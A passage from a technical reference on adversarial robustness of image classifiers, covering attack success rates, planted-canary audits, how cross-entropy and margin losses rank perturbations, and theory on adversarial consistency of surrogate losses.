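They also tested five ImageNet networks on a million images collected from the web. These images have no labels, so an attack succeeded if it changed the network's own prediction. Under their two-stage attack, each network kept its prediction on fewer than 19 per cent of the images, compared with more than 59 per cent on the ImageNet test set. With a plain gradient search, the rates were 20.3 to 29.5 per cent for cross-entropy, 16.9 to 21.0 per cent for the logit margin and 16.8 to 18.9 per cent for the probability margin. For one network, the rates for cross-entropy and the logit margin differed by only 0.04 percentage points. Using more images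 makes the averages more precise but cannot separate ranking failures from search failures.

### Planted training images

Jung and Szyller planted relabelled images, called canaries, in the training data of CIFAR-10 networks. They chose images they expected to lie near a decision boundary and replaced each label with the wrong class that a reference network scored highest. After training, they searched the ball around each canary for a perturbation that restored the original label.

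With standard adversarial training and 1 per cent canaries, the search restored the label of 91.10 per cent of the canaries that the network had learned. An ordinary attack at the same radius, 8/255, succeeded on 36.82 per cent of correctly classified images. The two figures describe different images, and the selection favoured vulnerable ones. The gap therefore shows that average accuracy can hide especially vulnerable images, but it does not show that the ordinary attack missed errors.

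The audit does not compare losses or count misordered pairs, and Jung and Szyller do not know in advance whether a restoring perturbation exists. The 8.9 per cent of failures could therefore come from misranking, from the search, or from balls that contain no such perturbation. A planted test could separate these cases if it recorded, for each image, one perturbation known to work and its loss.

### How often outputs fall in the overlap range

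Cross-entropy can give an adversarial perturbation a lower loss than a safe one only if both losses lie in the overlap range. In that case, the network gives its predicted class a probability below one half at the safe perturbation, and gives the true class a probability above 1/K at the adversarial one.

A very confident network seldom gives a misclassified perturbation less loss than a safe one. If it gives the true class a probability of 0.99 at safe perturbations and 0.01 at adversarial ones, the losses are 0.01 and 4.6, and the condition holds by a wide margin. If the probability of the true class drops to 0.4 at a safe perturbation, the loss there is 0.92, which is more than the loss at any misclassified perturbation where that probability is between 0.4 and 0.5. Lower confidence therefore makes violations possible at more perturbations, but not certain.

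*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks were generally less confident on both clean and attacked images. Under projected gradient ascent, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones.

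Grabinski and colleagues plot these results as averages without listing the values, so we cannot tell from them what share of outputs has a confidence below one half. Two of the robust networks have unusually low confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. One normalises its features and last-layer weights, and the other is an ensemble of three networks. Both would be good candidates for a direct count of misordered pairs.

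Confidence also changes during training. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, studied robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks during adversarial training and then declines. The network was less certain about perturbed training images at its peak than after the last epoch, and training that deliberately reduced certainty improved robustness further. If this also holds on test images, cross-entropy has more room to misorder perturbations when the network is at its peak. But they measured certainty by the variance of the logits, which does not determine the probability of the true class.

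### Counting misordered pairs

None of these studies measures how often trained networks violate the monotone loss condition. A direct test could work as follows:

1. Select images that the network classifies correctly but a strong attack can fool, so that each ball contains both safe and adversarial perturbations.
2. Collect perturbations of both kinds from each ball, by running attacks with several losses and saving the points they visit.
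3. Compute the cross-entropy at every point and count the pairs in which the safe perturbation has more loss than the adversarial one.
4. Repeat the count with the logit margin. It should be zero, so any misordered pair reveals a programming mistake.

Suppose the adversarial losses in one ball are 0.75, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0, and the safe ones are 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The safe perturbation has the higher loss in five of the 20 pairs, or 25 per cent. When there are no ties, this share is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. An adversarial perturbation still has the largest loss, so an attack that found the maximum of this sample would succeed. The test should therefore also record how often a safe perturbation has the largest loss.

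How often a test finds violations of the condition depends on how the tester collects the perturbations. Random perturbations are mostly safe and often have low loss, while a cross-entropy attack finds adversarial ones with high loss, so comparing the two groups would make violations look rare. A more demanding test would search for safe perturbations with as much loss as possible and adversarial ones with as little as possible. The condition fails if any safe perturbation has more loss than an adversarial one, but a search that finds no such pair may have missed it.

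A tester can also measure violations at the decision boundary, because the condition requires the same cross-entropy at every boundary point in the ball. Repeatedly halving the line segment between a safe and an adversarial perturbation locates one such point. The tester can repeat this for many pairs and compare the losses.

In a network with ten classes and thousands of inputs, the cross-entropy loss is very unlikely to be exactly the same all along the boundary. Almost every ball that contains both safe and misclassified perturbations therefore probably violates the condition for cross-entropy, if only slightly. The spread of losses along the boundary and the share of misordered pairs would be more informative than the number of balls with at least one violation.

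## Why correct ranking of perturbations does not guarantee a robust classifier

The monotone loss condition compares perturbations of one input under one fixed network. That is enough for an attack, but training requires comparing different networks. Training minimizes the worst-case surrogate risk, which is the largest loss in the ball around each input, averaged over the data. Even if two networks both satisfy the condition, the one with the lower surrogate risk may have the higher robust error.

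Suppose two networks classify two images into two classes with the logistic loss, so a loss of log 2 (0.693) or more means an error.

| Network | Largest loss, image 1 | Largest loss, image 2 | Average | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| High confidence | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.405 | 50% |

With two classes, the logistic loss ranks every perturbation correctly for both networks. Training still selects the high-confidence network, because its very low loss on one image outweighs its error on the other.

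Such reversals would matter less if they disappeared as training approached the lowest possible risk. Whether they do depends on a property called consistency.

### Consistency and calibration

For two classes, let the loss again be φ(y·f(x)) with φ non-increasing. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, call φ adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, the robust error of a sequence of classifiers approaches its lowest possible value whenever their worst-case surrogate risk approaches its own. Both lowest values are taken over all measurable functions, so the definition does not account for the limits of any particular network.

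Without perturbations, most common losses are consistent. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex φ is consistent exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative, as it does for the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. The problem is easy because it splits into separate problems for each input. If an input has label 1 with probability η, its score α only has to minimise

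η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α)

The theory behind TRADES requires the loss to be calibrated. A loss is calibrated if, at every input, minimizing the expected loss at that input also minimizes the probability of error there. In ordinary classification, calibration and consistency are equivalent for continuous losses of this form.

With perturbations, the problem can no longer be solved separately at each input, because the score at one point affects the largest loss around every input within distance ε of it. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out that calibration is still necessary for consistency but need not be sufficient. They also prove that no convex φ is calibrated in the adversarial setting, so none is adversarially consistent.

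### Classifiers that are always wrong under attack

Meunier and colleagues prove this with a single input that has each label half the time. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes a version in which both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε and the two labels are equally likely. For each positive whole number n, the score is 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else.

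1. Every data point is within ε of the centre, so the perturbation ball around it contains the centre as well as other points.
2. If the label is 1, the attacker picks a point other than the centre, where the score is −1/n. If the label is −1, the attacker picks the centre, where the score is 1/n. Both are errors, so the robust error is 100 per cent for every n.
3. In both cases the largest loss is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows.
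4. No classifier has a worst-case surrogate risk below φ(0). The worst-case risk is at least the ordinary risk, and for a convex φ the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0).

The surrogate risk therefore approaches its optimum while the classifiers stay wrong on every input. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust error of only 50 per cent, which is the lowest possible because the labels are random.

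The table gives values for the logistic loss, whose lowest possible risk here is 0.693.

| Score | Worst-case surrogate risk | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| ±1/10, changing sign at the centre | 0.744 | 100% |
| ±1/100, changing sign at the centre | 0.698 | 100% |
| 1/10 everywhere | 0.694 | 50% |
| 1 everywhere | 0.813 | 50% |

The classifier in the second row has a lower surrogate risk than the one in the last row, but it makes twice as many errors under attack.

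The monotone loss condition holds in its strict form throughout. For an input with label 1, the only safe perturbation leads to the centre. With n = 10, its loss is 0.644, while every adversarial perturbation has a loss of 0.744. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore always finds an error. But both losses approach log 2 as n grows, so the loss for an error becomes barely higher than the loss for a correct prediction.

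The same argument works without the isolated point at the centre. The score can instead be h(x)/n, where h is a continuous function that lies between −1 and 1, is positive near the centre and is negative more than ε/4 from it. Every perturbation ball around a data point still contains points with scores of both signs, and no loss exceeds φ(−1/n).

With two classes, the perturbation with the largest margin also has the largest logistic loss, so giving the attacker and the defender separate objectives, as Robey and colleagues propose, does not change the training problem.

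### The criterion for adversarial consistency

The counterexample works because a score of zero is optimal when the two labels are equally likely. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only obstacle. They assume that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing and tends to zero for large scores. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) over all α is below φ(0)

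The logistic loss does not satisfy the strict inequality, because both sides equal log 2. The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0)) for a positive constant ρ, does satisfy it. This loss equals 1 at a score of zero, but a score of ρ gives losses of 0 and 1 for the two labels, which average to ½.

The table shows how the criterion applies to the four two-class losses from the earlier section on loss functions and to two losses that pass it. The shifted sigmoid is 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)), here with τ = 1.

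| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest average at even odds | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (natural logarithm) | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid, 1 − tanh(α) | 1 | 1 | no |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |

All six losses satisfy the strict monotone loss condition for every network, so the condition does not imply adversarial consistency. The sigmoid also shows that a nonconvex loss can be inconsistent. Its values at α and −α always add up to 2, so when both classes are equally likely, every score has the same expected loss, including zero. Meunier and colleagues introduced the shift to break this tie and conjectured that the shifted losses were consistent, which Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed.

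Their proof that the criterion is sufficient has four main steps:

1. Choose an optimal attack, meaning perturbed versions of the two classes that make the lowest achievable surrogate risk as high as possible.
2. If a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest worst-case surrogate risk, it also approaches the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on these perturbed data.
3. The criterion implies that scores between −c and c, for some positive c, are worse than the best score by at least a fixed amount, whatever the odds of the labels. The share of perturbed data with such scores must therefore shrink to zero.
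4. The remaining correct scores have losses below φ(c), which is strictly less than φ(0). The loss of an error is at least φ(0), so the optimal attack cannot keep missing a fixed share of the errors while its loss approaches the largest loss.

For a convex loss, the third step fails where the labels are equally likely, because scores near zero are then nearly optimal. The attack does not cause this failure, since Frank proves that any optimal attack for the surrogate risk, in the sense of the first step, is also optimal for the 0-1 loss.

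A classifier's excess robust error is at most its excess worst-case ρ-margin risk, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. This holds because the lowest possible robust error equals the lowest possible worst-case ρ-margin risk, and the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss.

This guarantee assumes that training gets close to the minimum. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every error, so its gradient is zero wherever the score has the wrong sign. If the network misclassifies an input throughout its ball, gradient-based training therefore can't use that input to improve. Convex losses don't have this problem, which is one reason to use them even though they are not adversarially consistent.

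### Restricted classes of classifiers

Training searches only the hypothesis class H, the set of functions that a chosen type of model can represent. The corresponding properties, H-calibration and H-consistency, compare a classifier with the best one in H.

In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), Zhong summarises two earlier studies of the adversarial case. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed that convex losses are not calibrated for linear models, and gave conditions under which some non-convex losses are. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues extended these results to general nonlinear classes in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021). They also showed that H-calibration does not guarantee H-consistency in the adversarial setting, and proposed extra conditions under which it does.

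Meunier and colleagues object that the 0-1 loss in both studies counts a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. This reference uses the same definition. When an input is equally likely to have either label, a convex loss is lowest at zero, where this definition gives an error of 100 per cent instead of 50. Convex losses then appear to fail even without an attacker. The objection does not apply to the uniform-ball counterexample because its scores are never zero.

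Consistency also guarantees nothing about a classifier whose surrogate risk is only close to the minimum. Zhong therefore studies H-consistency bounds, which limit how far a classifier's error can exceed the lowest error in H, given how far its surrogate risk exceeds the lowest surrogate risk in H. Zhong proves that, for most hypothesis classes used in practice, no useful bound exists when the surrogate is the largest value in the ball of a convex loss or the sigmoid loss. The ρ-margin loss does have such bounds.

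Zhong also gives adversarial H-consistency guarantees for smooth adversarial variants of comp-sum losses, a family that includes cross-entropy. Training with these variants gave higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in every setting tested. This improvement could also come from easier optimisation, so the experimental results and the guarantees are separate evidence.

### Data for which convex losses are consistent

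A loss is not adversarially consistent if it fails for even one data distribution. The uniform ball is an unusual distribution because its classes are indistinguishable even before the attack. Frank calls it "fairly atypical" and, in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024), identifies the distributions that cause the failure.

Frank proves that, for a data distribution with a probability density, a convex loss is adversarially consistent for that distribution if and only if the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. A region is optimal if the classifier that predicts 1 exactly on that region has the lowest possible robust error. Two optimal regions are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains their intersection and lies inside their union is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy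 if all optimal regions are equivalent in this sense.

On the uniform ball, "always 1" and "always −1" are both optimal. The counterexample uses the region containing only the centre, which lies between them but has a robust error of 100 per cent, so the two classifiers are not equivalent.

Whether the optimal classifier is unique can depend on the radius. For two equally likely, normally distributed classes with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold at zero has a robust error of 15.9 per cent at radius 0, 30.9 per cent at radius 0.5 and 50 per cent at radius 1. At radius 1, the attacker can shift both classes onto the same distribution, and the two constant classifiers also become optimal. Convex losses are therefore consistent for radii below 1, half the distance between the means, and inconsistent from 1 upwards. If the classes instead have the same mean and different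 standard deviations, the optimal classifier is unique at every radius.

Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has no robust error, every loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense is adversarially consistent. The CIFAR-10 training images appear to meet this condition, because the distances that Yang and colleagues measured leave no overlap between balls of radius 8/255 around images with different labels. Inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain why a network fails to become robust on those images, though it could still matter for the underlying distribution.

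However, Frank cites a well-behaved distribution for which the best ordinary classifier is unique but the best robust classifier is not unique at any positive perturbation radius. General conditions for uniqueness are still unknown, and the available methods for checking it mostly apply to one-dimensional data.

### From surrogate risk to robust error

Consistency does not show how low the surrogate risk must be for the robust error to be near its minimum. Frank's 2025 paper gives bounds for three cases. The excess of a risk is the amount by which it exceeds its minimum.

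If the lowest robust error is zero, then

excess robust error ≤ excess surrogate risk / φ(0)

For the logistic loss, this is the familiar division by log 2.

The next bound allows errors that no classifier can avoid, but requires the labels to be clearly uneven after an optimal attack. Suppose that the probability of label 1 differs from one half by at least a at almost every attacked input. Let C(q) be the lowest surrogate risk at an input with label probability q. If C(½ − a) is below φ(0), then

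excess robust error ≤ 2.618 · excess surrogate risk / (φ(0) − C(½ − a))

where 2.618 is (3 + √5)/2. In one of Frank's examples, the data lie on two intervals separated by a gap of at least 2ε. The probability of label 1 is ¼ on one interval and ¾ on the other, so a is ¼. For the logistic loss, C(¼) is 0.562 and the excess surrogate risk is multiplied by about 20. An excess of 0.01 therefore limits the excess robust error to 20 percentage points. If a falls to 0.01, the multiplier rises to about 13,000, and the bound is useless in practice.

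For an adversarially consistent loss, *a* can be zero, so the bound holds for every distribution. With *a* = 0, the multiplier for the ρ-margin loss is 5.24, but Frank and Niles-Weed obtain 1 by a direct argument. The general bound is therefore not always tight, and Frank leaves open how far it can be improved.

The remaining bound applies to convex losses whenever the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy, even if some attacked inputs have nearly even odds. It weakens as the share of attacked data with nearly even odds increases. For two normal distributions whose means are close together, Frank's estimate of this share grows in proportion to 1/(distance between the means − 2ε), so the bound breaks down at the radius where consistency fails.

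### Ordering every pair of classifiers

Even a consistent loss can rank two classifiers wrongly when neither is close to optimal. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, ask which losses never rank classifiers wrongly. They allow attacks that share a perturbation budget across the data set. Bounding the Wasserstein distance of order p by ε limits the average p-th power of the distances the images move to ε^p. With p = 1, for example, the attacker may move half the images by 2ε and leave the rest unchanged. With p = ∞, each image has its own limit of ε, as in the usual test.

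The shared budget makes the attack much stronger. On CIFAR-10, the same search reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.6 per cent on clean images to 58.5 per cent at p = ∞, 25.2 per cent at p = 2 and 12.9 per cent at p = 1.

Their Theorem 1 states that a loss orders all classifiers by robust error, for every data set and radius, if and only if it has the form

loss = b_y + a · (0-1 loss)

where a is a positive constant and b_y depends only on the label. The table at the start of this section illustrates why. If some correct outputs have less loss than others, a classifier can make up for a few errors by being very confident elsewhere. Errors must also have equal losses, because otherwise one severe error could outweigh two mild ones. Every loss of this form satisfies the strict monotone loss condition, but the logit margin and even the adversarially consistent ρ-margin loss do not have this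 form.

Theorem 2 shows how large the reversal can be. It applies if some correct output has less loss than every error, and the greatest lower bound of the loss on errors is no higher than the least upper bound of the loss on correct outputs. Then, for every positive radius, there is a data set on which a classifier with no robust error has higher surrogate risk than one whose robust error is as close to 100 per cent as desired. Cross-entropy, the logit margin and the difference-of-logits ratio all meet these conditions. The logit margin meets the second because its loss on correct outputs can be arbitrarily close to zero from below, and its loss on errors starts at zero.

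In the construction for p = ∞, the data lie on a line, with 99% at 0 and the rest at 3ε, and every label is 1. The attacker can reach the point ε from 0 but not from 3ε.

| Score | Average largest logistic loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 at the point ε, 10 elsewhere | 0.687 | 99% |
| 0.01 everywhere | 0.688 | 0% |

This is compatible with the guarantee that a low worst-case loss rules out errors, because neither classifier's loss is low enough for the guarantee to be of much use. Dividing each worst-case loss by log 2 gives an upper bound on the robust error of about 99 per cent.

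A gap between the losses of correct and incorrect outputs limits the reversal but does not prevent it. With ten classes, Ahmadian and colleagues add log 10 to the cross-entropy of every error, so every error has a loss of at least 3.00 and every correct output has a loss below 2.30. A classifier without robust errors can then have a higher loss than another classifier only if the other's robust error is below 2.30/3.00, or 77 per cent.

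Le and colleagues also compared the ResNet-18 with eight other trained CIFAR-10 networks to look for reversals. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at every p shown. They used the highest cross-entropy among candidate perturbations from a search for the nearest errors. That search stops just past the decision boundary, so the two networks could rank differently by the largest cross-entropy in the whole ball.

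Le and colleagues also compared the networks on data sets of one unmodified image each. They chose images that one network misclassified and for which the other classified every candidate perturbation correctly. The network that was wrong had the lower cross-entropy each time. These reversals are possible because the cross-entropy ranges of correct and incorrect outputs overlap, so a correct output can have a higher loss than an error. The logit margin could not produce them, because it gives every correct output a lower loss than every error. However, averaging over many images can produce a reversal even with the logit margin, as the two-image example shows, so the reversal on the full test set could occur with either loss.
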